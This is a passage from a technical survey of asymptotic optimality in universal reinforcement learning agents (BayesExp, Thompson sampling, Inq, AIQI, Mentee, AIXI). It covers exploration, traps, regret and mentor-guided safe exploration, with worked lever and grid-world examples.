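Information gain is zero if the weights stay the same, which makes it a better guide than surprise. An agent that looked for unpredictable percepts would keep pulling a lever known to give random rewards, although it would learn nothing from the results.

BayesExp uses a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero. If some policy has an expected information gain above $\varepsilon_t$ over the $\varepsilon_t$-effective horizon, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again.

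For the lever agent with a weight of 0.05 for "B good" and $\gamma=0.9$, pulling B would reveal which environment it is in. The expected information gain is $0.05\ln 20+0.95\ln(1/0.95)$, about 0.199. With thresholds $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$, BayesExp exploits through step 127. At step 128 the threshold drops below this gain, and the agent explores for 16 steps, during which it pulls B. It then has nothing left to learn, so it pulls the better lever forever.

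The reason that exploration becomes rare is that there is only a limited amount to learn. The total information that an agent can expect to gain in its lifetime is at most the entropy of its prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\ln(1/w_\nu)$. Each exploration phase before step $t$ has an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$, so the agent expects at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_t$ phases. In the true environment the expected number can be larger by a factor of at most $1/w_\mu$. Since no phase is longer than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, the expected share of time spent exploring is at most

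$$\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w_\mu}\cdot\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t\,t}.$$

With suitable thresholds, this bound goes to zero if the horizon becomes negligible relative to the agent's age. Geometric discounting and the subgeometric function $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ both meet this condition, but $1/(t(t+1))$ does not. When the agent is exploiting, its expected information gain is at most $\varepsilon_t$ under every policy. The mixture's predictions are then nearly correct for every policy, including those the agent does not follow, so the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in the true environment. BayesExp is therefore weakly optimal, including in stochastic environments.

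Adding exploration can even make the agent easier to approximate. Leike shows that AIXI is not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one. But at least one weakly asymptotically optimal agent is limit computable.

### Acting on a sampled environment

In 1933, William Thompson proposed another way to explore, for a choice between two treatments. In the version Leike analyses, the agent draws an environment $\rho$ from its current beliefs, follows the $\rho$-optimal policy for an $\varepsilon_t$-effective horizon, and then draws again. The tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ falls to zero, so the agent follows each new policy for longer.

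The lever agent with a weight of 0.05 draws "B good" once in 20 blocks on average. If each block lasts 22 steps, it pulls A for an average of 19 blocks, or 418 steps, before it tries B. The probability that it has not tried B after $n$ blocks is $0.95^n$, which goes to zero.

The 2016 proof that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean covers every countable class of stochastic environments. With probability one, the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number. The agent therefore keeps drawing $\mu$ and following the $\mu$-optimal policy, and any environment that makes wrong forecasts about that policy loses weight. The same holds for the optimal policy of every other environment that keeps a substantial weight. After a long time, the sampled environment $\rho$ and the true environment $\mu$ are likely to agree about both optimal policies, so that

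$$V_\mu^*=V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu}\approx V_\rho^{\pi^*_\mu}\le V_\rho^{\pi^*_\rho}\approx V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho}.$$

The policy the agent follows is then nearly optimal in $\mu$. The horizon can grow at any rate, since the agent follows each sampled policy for a whole horizon.

This commitment also prevents strong optimality. Take the class from the previous section in which B may start to pay at some unknown step, with the same prior weights. Suppose B never pays and the agent last pulled it at step 10. Changes after step 10 now have a total probability of 1/1025, so after about a thousand blocks the agent draws an environment in which B has started to pay. If it then pulls B for the whole block, its value early in the block is almost 0.5 below the optimum. Some change after the latest trial always keeps a positive weight, so with probability one this happens infinitely often. But such blocks become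 extremely rare, so the expected gap still goes to zero.

### Optimism

Thompson sampling tries B only when it draws an environment in which B is good. Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied agents that don't depend on a random draw to explore. In a finite class of deterministic environments, their optimistic agent assumes it is in the environment with the highest value among those consistent with the history. It acts optimally for this environment until a percept contradicts it, and then chooses again. In the two-lever class, it pulls B at once, whatever weight a prior would give to "B good".

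The agent is strongly optimal in such a class. The optimal value in the environment it assumes is at least as high as in the true one. Either the agent achieves that value, which is then optimal in the true environment too, or a contradiction eliminates the assumed environment. A class of 100 environments allows at most 99 contradictions. With $\gamma=0.9$, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value can exceed 0.1 only in the last 22 steps up to a contradiction, and therefore on at most 2,178 steps in an infinite lifetime.

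An unlikely percept does not contradict a stochastic environment, so the agent instead drops an environment when its likelihood falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest likelihood. By the supermartingale argument used for self-optimizing policies, any one rival makes the agent drop the true environment with probability at most $z$. With 10 rivals and $z=0.001$, the agent therefore keeps the true environment with probability at least 99 per cent.

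Pure optimism fails in infinite classes of environments. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B may start to give a larger reward at any step. The class then always contains an environment in which B starts at the next step, so the optimistic agent pulls B forever. If B never gives a reward, the agent gets nothing, while A would have given it 0.5.

The remedy is to add environments to the agent's set slowly. Suppose one environment enters at each of steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent reconsiders its choice of hypothesis at every entry and every contradiction. The first million steps contain 19 entries and at most 19 contradictions. Once the true environment has entered, the gap exceeds 0.1 only shortly before a change of hypothesis, on fewer than 900 of those million steps. The share of such steps goes to zero, so an agent with a bounded horizon is weakly optimal in any countable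 class of deterministic environments.

### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

None of these agents is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), is strongly optimal in all such environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded.

Inq explores by means of *expeditions*. An $m$-step expedition is a complete plan for $m$ steps, which specifies an action for everything that could happen on the way. For each length $m$, Inq considers the expedition with the highest expected information gain. It considers the expeditions that could start now and also those that could have started $k$ steps ago, for every $k<m$. Let $G_{t-k}(m)$ be the expected gain of the best $m$-step expedition from step $t-k$. At step $t$, Inq takes the next action of that expedition with probability

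$$\rho_t(m,k)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,G_{t-k}(m)\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The term $1/(m^2(m+1))$ keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. There are $m$ possible starting points for each length, so expeditions of length $m$ have a combined probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these bounds add up to 1 over all $m$. Because of the other term, the agent is less likely to follow an expedition when it expects to learn less from it.

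Inq makes a new random decision at every step. To complete a three-step expedition, it must choose that expedition three times in a row, each time with probability at most 1/36, so the chance of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656. If Inq instead bound itself to finishing long expeditions, its value would collapse each time it started one. At each step, Inq must also be able to continue expeditions that started earlier, so that it has some chance of completing each one.

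With $\eta=1$ and a weight of 0.05 for "B good", Inq tries B with probability at least 0.199 at every step, so it first tries B within about five steps on average. After that, new expeditions yield no information. The agent may still follow expeditions that began earlier, but by the tenth step after it first tries B, their total probability is at most 1/11.

Inq also finds rewards that agents with a fixed exploration schedule can miss. In the earlier example, *down* gives a reward only after the agent has played it at one of a series of increasingly rare steps. As long as Inq has not tested this possibility, the possibility's weight and the expected information gain from playing *down* at those steps do not fall towards zero. The probability that Inq explores at those steps therefore stays above a fixed positive number, so it eventually finds the reward.

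### Why Inq's exploration fades

The proof of strong optimality again relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain, so the prior must have finite entropy. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ have infinite entropy because they put too much weight on environments with long programs. Cohen and colleagues instead use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$. These fall fast enough with program length to make the entropy finite, and they still give every computable environment a positive weight.

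Inq completes the best $m$-step expedition from step $t$ with a probability of at least $\rho_t(m,0)^m$. That expedition has an expected gain of at least $\rho_t(m,0)/\eta$. The step therefore contributes at least $\rho_t(m,0)^{m+1}/\eta$ to the information that Inq can expect to collect. Summing over every $m$-th step, so that the expeditions do not overlap, gives at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. There are $m$ such series of steps, and the change from the mixture to the true environment costs a factor of $1/w_\mu$:

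$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{t}\rho_t(m,0)^{m+1}\le\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w_\mu}.$$

A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, so its terms go to zero. Each exploration probability therefore goes to zero. Their total does too, because expeditions of length $M$ or more have a combined probability of at most $1/M$, and there are only finitely many lengths below $M$.

With an entropy of 1, a prior weight of 0.05 and $\eta=1$, the bound is high enough to allow three-step expeditions to keep their maximum probability of 1/36 for an expected 100 million steps.

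For a fixed $m$, the exploration probability can vanish only if the expected information gain of the best expedition, and therefore of every $m$-step plan, also vanishes. A plan's expected gain is the weighted average, over all environments, of the divergence between each environment's forecasts and the mixture's. The true environment is one of these and keeps a positive weight, so its forecasts and the mixture's must converge for every $m$-step plan. For AIXI, this convergence holds only for the policy it follows.

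The last step of the argument uses a bounded horizon: for any $\varepsilon$, there is a fixed number of steps $m$ that covers all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, however old the agent is. Eventually the mixture's predictions for the next $m$ steps are correct for every plan, so the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in $\mu$. The probability that Inq follows that policy for all $m$ steps goes to one. For example, with $m=44$ and a total exploration probability of 0.001 per step, exploration adds at most 0.045 to the gap.

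If the horizon grows without limit, $m$ has to grow too. Forecasts over any fixed number of steps still converge, but the horizon may extend to later steps faster than the agent learns to predict them. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

### The grid-world comparison

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The agents moved through grids of $10\times10$ and $20\times20$ cells. One cell in each grid held a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered it. All three agents used $\gamma=0.99$, planned six steps ahead and estimated the value of their plans from 600 simulated continuations. Inq's constant $\eta$ was 1, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

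On the small grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the large grid, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. The paper's explanation is that Thompson sampling often draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than six steps away. The planner then finds no reward within reach, and the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to enter new cells, because each new cell gives them information about where the dispenser is.

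The text gives no scores or statistical tests, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The short planning horizon of six steps also puts Thompson sampling at a disadvantage it does not have in theory. With $\gamma=0.99$, six steps carry only 6 per cent of the discount weight, and it takes 230 steps to cover 90 per cent. The experiment supports the narrower claim that seeking information is a workable way to search a grid. It does not test strong optimality, and in the simple task of visiting new cells, Inq's more careful rule gave no visible advantage over BayesExp.

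### An agent without a model of the environment

All the agents so far maintain hypotheses about the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI, an agent that instead directly predicts its own return, the discounted reward that follows an action. It uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors, each of which maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over returns. AIQI picks a random action with probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

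Its guarantee is slightly weaker than strong optimality. With probability one, the gap eventually stays below any number greater than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. This is still a demanding standard, since Lattimore and Hutter's construction shows that no deterministic policy meets it for $\varepsilon<1/4$. The theorem assumes geometric discounting and the following settings:

- The exploration rate $\tau$ is positive and at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$.
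- The agent counts rewards over $H$ steps, where $H$ is an effective horizon that leaves out at most a share $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the weight.
- It rounds returns down to a multiple of $1/M$, with $M\ge10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$.
- It uses $N$ predictors in rotation, with $N\ge H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$, because the return of an action becomes known only after $H$ steps.

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these conditions permit $\tau=0.001$, $H=66$, $M=1000$ and $N=104$.

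Suppose AIQI starts out preferring lever A and B is good. With two levers and $\tau=0.001$, it pulls B about once in 2,000 steps. From these pulls it learns that pulling B once and then returning to its usual pulls of A has a return of 0.55, while pulling A has a return of 0.5. It then switches to B, and the return of B rises towards 1. Its random actions never stop, so its return stays about 0.00025 below 1.

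The proof follows the same outline. Random exploration gives every action a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions. Any short sequence of actions therefore has a positive probability, and the predictions become accurate even for sequences that AIQI would not choose. AIQI then takes nearly the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. If this is true at each of the next several dozen steps, its whole policy is nearly optimal. However, the probability of a sequence can be tiny. For the settings above and two actions, the proof uses sequences of 39 actions, each of which may have a probability as low as $10^{-129}$.

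The main assumption is a *grain of truth*, which means that each mixture must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns, given its own policy and the true environment. This is circular, because the policy depends on the predictions. A computable true environment is enough for Inq, but a mixture of all computable return predictors may not be enough for AIQI, since AIQI itself may not be computable.

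The condition can be met using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The condition holds if the mixtures contain every return predictor that a program with such an oracle can estimate, and the environment is also estimable in this way. Every computable environment is, because its program can ignore the oracle. The result extends to discount functions for which the ratio $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ eventually stays below some number less than 1, but this excludes every discount function whose horizon grows without limit.

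AIQI learns the returns of the policy that produced its data, so it can choose badly when it learns from another agent's behaviour. In the paper's counterexample, an episode gives a reward of 1 only if the agent plays action 1 throughout. Suppose that an episode lasts two steps, that any other first action gives 0.3, and that the earlier agent, after starting with action 1, played it again only 15 per cent of the time. AIQI then estimates that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15, and it prefers an action that gives 0.3. A policy that always plays action 1 would get the full reward, so AIQI is not self-optimizing even when the class contains only this environment.

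### The agents compared

The guarantees in the table hold under the stated conditions on the discount function. BayesExp and Inq also require a prior with finite entropy.

| Agent | Optimality | Environments | Discounting | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst exploration | Weak | Deterministic computable | Geometric | Random actions in bursts of about $\log t$ steps |
| BayesExp | Weak | Stochastic computable | Horizon negligible relative to age | Most informative policy for one horizon, if its expected gain exceeds a threshold |
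| Thompson sampling | In mean | Stochastic computable | Any with a finite sum | Optimal policy of a sampled environment for one horizon |
| Optimistic agent | Strong | Finite deterministic class | Any with a finite sum | Optimal policy of the most promising environment |
| Optimistic agent with a slowly growing set | Weak | Deterministic computable | Bounded horizon | The same, within the current set |
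| Inq | Strong | Stochastic computable | Bounded horizon | Informative expeditions, with a new random decision at each step |
| AIQI | Strong, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Any class that meets the grain-of-truth condition | Geometric or faster | Random actions at a constant rate |

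## Traps, regret and the worth of asymptotic optimality

AIXI fails every version of asymptotic optimality, while the agents just described satisfy at least one. This counts against AIXI only if asymptotic optimality is worth having. Leike and Hutter called weak asymptotic optimality the only possible nontrivial notion on their list but doubted that it was a good criterion.

### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

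Suppose an environment has three states: a meadow, a pit and a crossroads where the agent starts. At the crossroads neither lever gives any reward, but A leads to the meadow and B to the pit. In the meadow A gives a reward of 0.8 and B gives 0.7. In the pit both levers give 0.1. Once the agent enters the meadow or the pit, it can never leave.

| Policy | Value from step 2 on | Optimal value from there | Gap |
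|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pull A once, then always B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Always pull B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Always pulling B meets all four versions of asymptotic optimality in this environment. The policy in the middle row earns seven times as much but meets none of them. The gap measures only how much better another policy could do from the same history, so it is zero in the pit, where no policy can do better.

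*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* acknowledges that asymptotic optimality therefore gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can even become weakly optimal by entering one, since it has nothing left to learn in the pit but would still have to find out which lever is better in the meadow.

### Why the agent must pull the dangerous lever

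Asymptotic optimality can also force an agent into a trap. In the two environments from the discussion of self-optimizing policies, lever A gives reward 0.5, and the first pull of lever B leads to reward 1 forever in one environment and reward 0 forever in the other. Where B leads to reward 1, an agent that never pulls it stays 0.5 short of optimal, so an asymptotically optimal agent must pull B with probability one. Until it does, it receives the same percepts in both environments and behaves the same way, so it also pulls B with probability one where B leads to reward 0.

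This argument holds whatever the agent believes. Even if it gives the good outcome a probability of one in a billion, it must still pull B at some point. If B leads to reward 0, pulling it brings the agent no closer to optimality, since its gap was already zero while it stayed with A.

Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2020. It concerns any event $E$ that the agent could bring about, such as its own destruction. They call $E$ *accessible infinitely often* if there are

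- a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$,
- a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often,
- a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$,

such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from any such situation causes $E$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. A cliff that the agent passes every day is an example. If the event is not accessible infinitely often, they say that it becomes inaccessible.

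Their theorem also assumes that the agent's value does not approach 1 in the true environment $\mu$, which they call the "No Heaven Assumption". Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. For example, if an environment gives a reward of 1 at every second step and 0 otherwise, the value with $\gamma=0.9$ alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one every event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. When $E$ is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as killed in the first case and incapacitated in the second.

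The proof rests on the Try Everything Lemma, which states that the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out a one-step plan only $n-1$ times. Let $\nu$ be an environment that copies $\mu$ until the plan's $n$-th execution and gives reward 1 forever afterwards. The agent never reaches that execution, so it behaves in $\nu$ as it does in $\mu$, and its value stays below 1 by a fixed margin. Each time the situation recurs, the plan's single action would give it a value of 1, so the gap in $\nu$ never closes. Since $\nu$ is computable if $\mu$ is, this contradicts strong optimality.

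The argument extends to plans of $k$ steps by induction. If the agent completes the first $k-1$ steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan, and the same argument applies to that action.

The theorem follows because each separate execution of $\pi^E$ causes $E$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, so the agent avoids $E$ through $n$ executions with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is below 1 per cent after 459 executions. A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but only if the dangerous situation takes up a positive share of all time steps, because such agents can neglect situations that become ever rarer.

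One of the paper's authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions by trying. Leike and Hutter made the same complaint about BayesExp, which must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

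### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem guarantees something weaker than the word "incapacitated" suggests. If someone fences off the cliff and removes every other danger, destruction becomes inaccessible, but the agent has lost no useful ability. Cohen and colleagues concede that an event could become inaccessible without the agent being truly incapacitated. They defend the word for advanced agents in the real world, where an agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous has usually lost much of its freedom to act.

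The theorem also gives no bound on when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent pulls a dangerous lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each pull destroys it with probability 0.01. Because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. But it has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving its first million steps, and an even chance of surviving nearly $10^{30}$ steps. Such a fixed schedule is too simple to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but it shows how long the destruction can take.

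### What a limit leaves open

Asymptotic optimality also places no limit on how long an agent can take to start acting well. An agent can act arbitrarily badly for a billion steps and then start running Inq, the strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, as though the next step were its first. The combined policy is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, because what remains of a computable environment after any finite history is itself a computable environment.

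Asymptotic optimality is in tension with discounting, which gives the present priority over the future. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after step 1,000 have a combined weight of about $10^{-46}$ at the start. An agent that cares about discounted reward from the first step is therefore practically indifferent to everything that asymptotic optimality measures. The paper on Thompson sampling notes this tension and says that finite-time guarantees would be ideal but are unlikely without further assumptions, because the class of environments is so large.

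### Regret

Regret counts losses from the first step. The regret of a policy $\pi$ over $m$ steps is the difference between the highest total reward that any policy can expect in the true environment and the total that $\pi$ can expect:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

Regret involves no discounting. The best policy $\pi'$ starts at the first step with its own history, so it need not fall into a trap that $\pi$ may be in. At the crossroads, always pulling A earns a total reward of 799.2 in 1,000 steps. Pulling A once and then always B has a regret of 99.9, while always pulling B has a regret of 699.3. Regret ranks these three policies correctly, which asymptotic optimality fails to do.

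An agent that has to learn can't avoid some regret, so we require only that its regret be sublinear, meaning that $R_m/m$ goes to zero. The policy's average reward then approaches the best possible average. Sublinear regret is the undiscounted version of self-optimization, with a single policy for all lifetimes.

The swapped heaven-or-hell pair rules out sublinear regret for AIXI's class, since any policy's regrets in the two environments add up to $m$. Kosoy (2019) stresses in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that traps make sublinear regret impossible even for a finite class of environments. Algorithms that achieve it in fairly general classes without traps do so by exploring at random, and if traps exist, these algorithms eventually enter every one they encounter.

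Regret and asymptotic optimality can also rank agents differently where there are no traps. The paper on Thompson sampling gives an example similar to this one. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.99. Of a hundred other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the best. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls lever 1 and loses 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 50 wrong levers on average before it finds the best one, even if it draws a new environment at every step. After 100 steps, the Bayesian agent has a regret of 1 and Thompson sampling has a regret of about 50. Their regrets are equal at about step 5,000, and after that Thompson sampling's stays lower. Only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal here, but an agent that lives for 1,000 steps would do better to stay with lever 1.

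### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

If an environment allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality in mean does imply sublinear regret. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter prove this in their paper on Thompson sampling. They call an environment $\mu$ *recoverable* if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

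The first term is the value at step $t$ for an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning. The second is the value at step $t$ for an agent that followed some other policy, however bad, before step $t$ and acts optimally from then on. At the crossroads the difference stays at $0.8-0.1=0.7$, so that environment is not recoverable. Bandits are always recoverable, because earlier pulls do not affect later rewards.

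Ryabko and Hutter used the word "recoverable" for a condition on the long-run average reward. Here it depends on the discount function too. Suppose the agent can climb out of the pit into the meadow by pulling A ten times in a row, for a reward of 0.1 each time. In terms of long-run averages, the fall then does no harm. The table shows how much value an agent at the bottom of the pit has lost, compared with one in the meadow:

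| Discount function | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | 0.27 | 0.034 |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 0.064 | 0.0007 |

Under geometric discounting the loss never shrinks, so the environment is not recoverable. To be recoverable, it would have to let the agent escape faster and faster. If the horizon grows without limit, the loss goes to zero. Under the same condition, all weakly communicating finite-state processes with hidden states are recoverable. Weakly communicating means roughly that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run.

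The theorem also places three conditions on the discount function:

- Every weight $\gamma_t$ is positive. Otherwise the agent can ignore some steps completely and lose reward there.
- The weights decrease steadily. If they swung between high and low values, the agent could take its losses at the steps with low weights, where regret counts them in full.
- The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ becomes negligible relative to $t$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. Otherwise the agent might spend a fixed share of its life exploring, again and again.

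Geometric discounting and $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ meet all three conditions, but $1/(t(t+1))$ fails the last. So for the pit with an exit, only the middle row of the table satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

The proof compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi_m$ that earns the most in $m$ steps. Let $d_k$ be the difference between their expected rewards at step $k$. By recoverability, the optimal value from step $t$ on is eventually almost the same whichever of the two policies the agent has followed until then. By asymptotic optimality in mean, $\pi$ almost attains that value, and $\pi_m$ cannot exceed it. So for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a step $t_0$ from which the discounted average of the future differences is always below $\varepsilon$. A lemma turns this into a bound on the plain average:

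$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m d_k\le\frac{t_0}{m}+\varepsilon+c_\varepsilon\,\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m},\qquad c_\varepsilon=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The three terms cover the steps before $t_0$, the small average loss after it, and the end of the period, where the discounted averages reach beyond step $m$. As $m$ grows, only $\varepsilon$ remains, because $H_m(\varepsilon)/m$ goes to zero. Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, regret is sublinear.

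Recoverability matters even in a variant of the pit that has a way out. If the climb takes 50 steps and gives no reward, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ values it at $0.8\cdot0.9^{50}$, or about 0.004, so it stays in the pit and collects 0.1 at every step. This is optimal under its own discounting, but its regret grows by 0.7 per step.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class if the discount function meets the three conditions. The theorem's converse is false. The lever agent that returns to the worse lever at every power of two has regret that grows only logarithmically, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean because the gap between its value and the optimal value does not converge to zero.

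Like asymptotic optimality, sublinear regret describes only a limit. A regret of $m/\ln\ln m$ is sublinear, but after a million steps it is still 38 per cent of the highest possible total reward. The theorem answers the objection about traps for recoverable environments, but it gives no rate, so it does not answer the objection about finite times.

### Assuming traps away, or asking for help

Kosoy notes that researchers commonly get around traps either by assuming that the environment has none or by letting the agent learn in episodes, with the environment reset after each one. Both approaches restore strong guarantees, as ergodicity did in Hutter's earlier result for Markov decision processes. Cohen and colleagues think that relying on such assumptions may have misled the field. A method that assumes normally distributed noise often fails only slightly when the noise has another distribution,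 but a method that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one is not.

An agent that cannot rule out traps needs information about them from a source other than its own experiments. Kosoy's agent can hand over control to an advisor, and it has a regret bound for a finite number of Markov decision processes with finitely many states. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a given state only after the advisor has taken it there. That rule does not help in general environments, where the same state may never recur.

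Their own agent, Mentee, acts Bayes-optimally except when it explores, and it explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The probability that it does so depends on how much it expects to learn, much as in Inq. If the horizon is bounded, the priors have finite entropy and the mentor's policy is among those that Mentee considers, then the probability of asking goes to zero and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V_\mu^{\pi^M}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<t})\Big)\ge0\quad\text{with probability one},$$

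where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ the mentor's. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and possibly better. Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for all computable environments that escapes their theorem on dangerous exploration.

The theorem compares Mentee with its mentor from the same position. Mentee can still fall into a trap while exploiting if it has drawn the wrong conclusions from what it has seen, as its designers admit. The inequality would still hold there, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Mentee is safer because a trustworthy mentor does the exploring, but the theorem does not account for this.

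Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in AIXIjs, a simulator for such agents (Aslanides, 2016). The agents moved through a $10\times10$ grid with reward dispensers. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for about 7 per cent of its actions.

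The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. It also omits a purely Bayes-optimal agent, which would have had good reason to stay put without that information. Under the experiment's prior, an unexplored cell had a 1/4 chance of being a trap, so the expected loss from the first step alone was 7.5. An agent could collect at most 6 over the planner's six-step horizon.

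In a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen summed up his view of safe exploration: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommends leaving it to a person or another trusted entity. The paper compares this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are reversible, until the child knows enough to recognise irreversible dangers.

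### AIXI's caution

AIXI's reluctance to explore is what makes it fail asymptotic optimality, and it can also keep AIXI out of traps. In the pair of environments with a safe lever A and an irreversible lever B, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls B if it gives the good outcome a probability above 0.5, and never pulls it if that probability is lower. The table shows the reward per step in the long run:

| Agent | B leads to reward 1 | B leads to reward 0 |
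|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, probability 0.01 for the good outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayes-optimal, probability 0.6 for the good outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Any asymptotically optimal agent | 1 | 0 |

If B leads to reward 0, the cautious agent in the first row has no regret, while every asymptotically optimal agent eventually loses 0.5 per step. If B leads to reward 1, the cautious agent loses 0.5 per step. Under the cautious agent's own prior, its expected loss is 0.005 per step, compared with 0.495 for an agent that has pulled B. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually pulls B whatever its evidence, just as an agent confident that B leads to reward 1 would.

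Caution thus helps only if the prior is right about the trap. The dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on lever A by making it expect a trap, even when B is harmless. The second row shows the opposite error. If B is a trap, an AIXI that is too optimistic about B pulls it at the first step, probably long before an agent such as Inq would.

This defence of AIXI does not apply where mistakes are reversible. In the original two-lever example, an agent that never tries lever B avoids the risk of losing 0.5 once, but gives up 0.5 at every step if B is good.

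## Bayes-optimality as the claim that remains

The cautious lever agent that never tries B makes no mistake by its own prior, because it expects less from trying B than from staying with A. AIXI meets the same standard, with a prior over its full class of environments. How much this matters depends on the reasons for maximising expected value under a prior, and for using AIXI's prior in particular.

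### What holds by construction

AIXI is by definition a policy $\pi^*_\xi$ with

$$V_\xi^{\pi^*_\xi}(h)\ge V_\xi^{\pi}(h)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every history }h.$$

Given AIXI's prior, no policy has a higher expected value than AIXI, at the start or later. This expectation is taken under the mixture of environments weighted by that prior, not under the true environment. *From AGI to ASI* gives this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and adds that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment.

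The guarantee for later histories largely follows from the one for the start. Suppose that $\pi$ has the highest value at the start, but that a rival $\tilde\pi$ does better after some history $h_{<t}$ that $\pi$ reaches with positive probability in the mixture. An agent could then follow $\pi$ and switch to $\tilde\pi$ at $h_{<t}$, which would raise its initial value by

$$\frac{\Gamma_t}{\Gamma_1}\;\xi^\pi(h_{<t})\,\big(V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}(h_{<t})-V_\xi^{\pi}(h_{<t})\big)>0,$$

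so $\pi$ did not have the highest value after all. With a weight of 0.2 for "B good", for example, always pulling B is worth 0.2. The history "B, reward 0" has probability 0.8, and switching to A there gains 0.5 on the remaining 0.9 of the discount weight. The gain is 0.36, which brings the total to the optimal 0.56.

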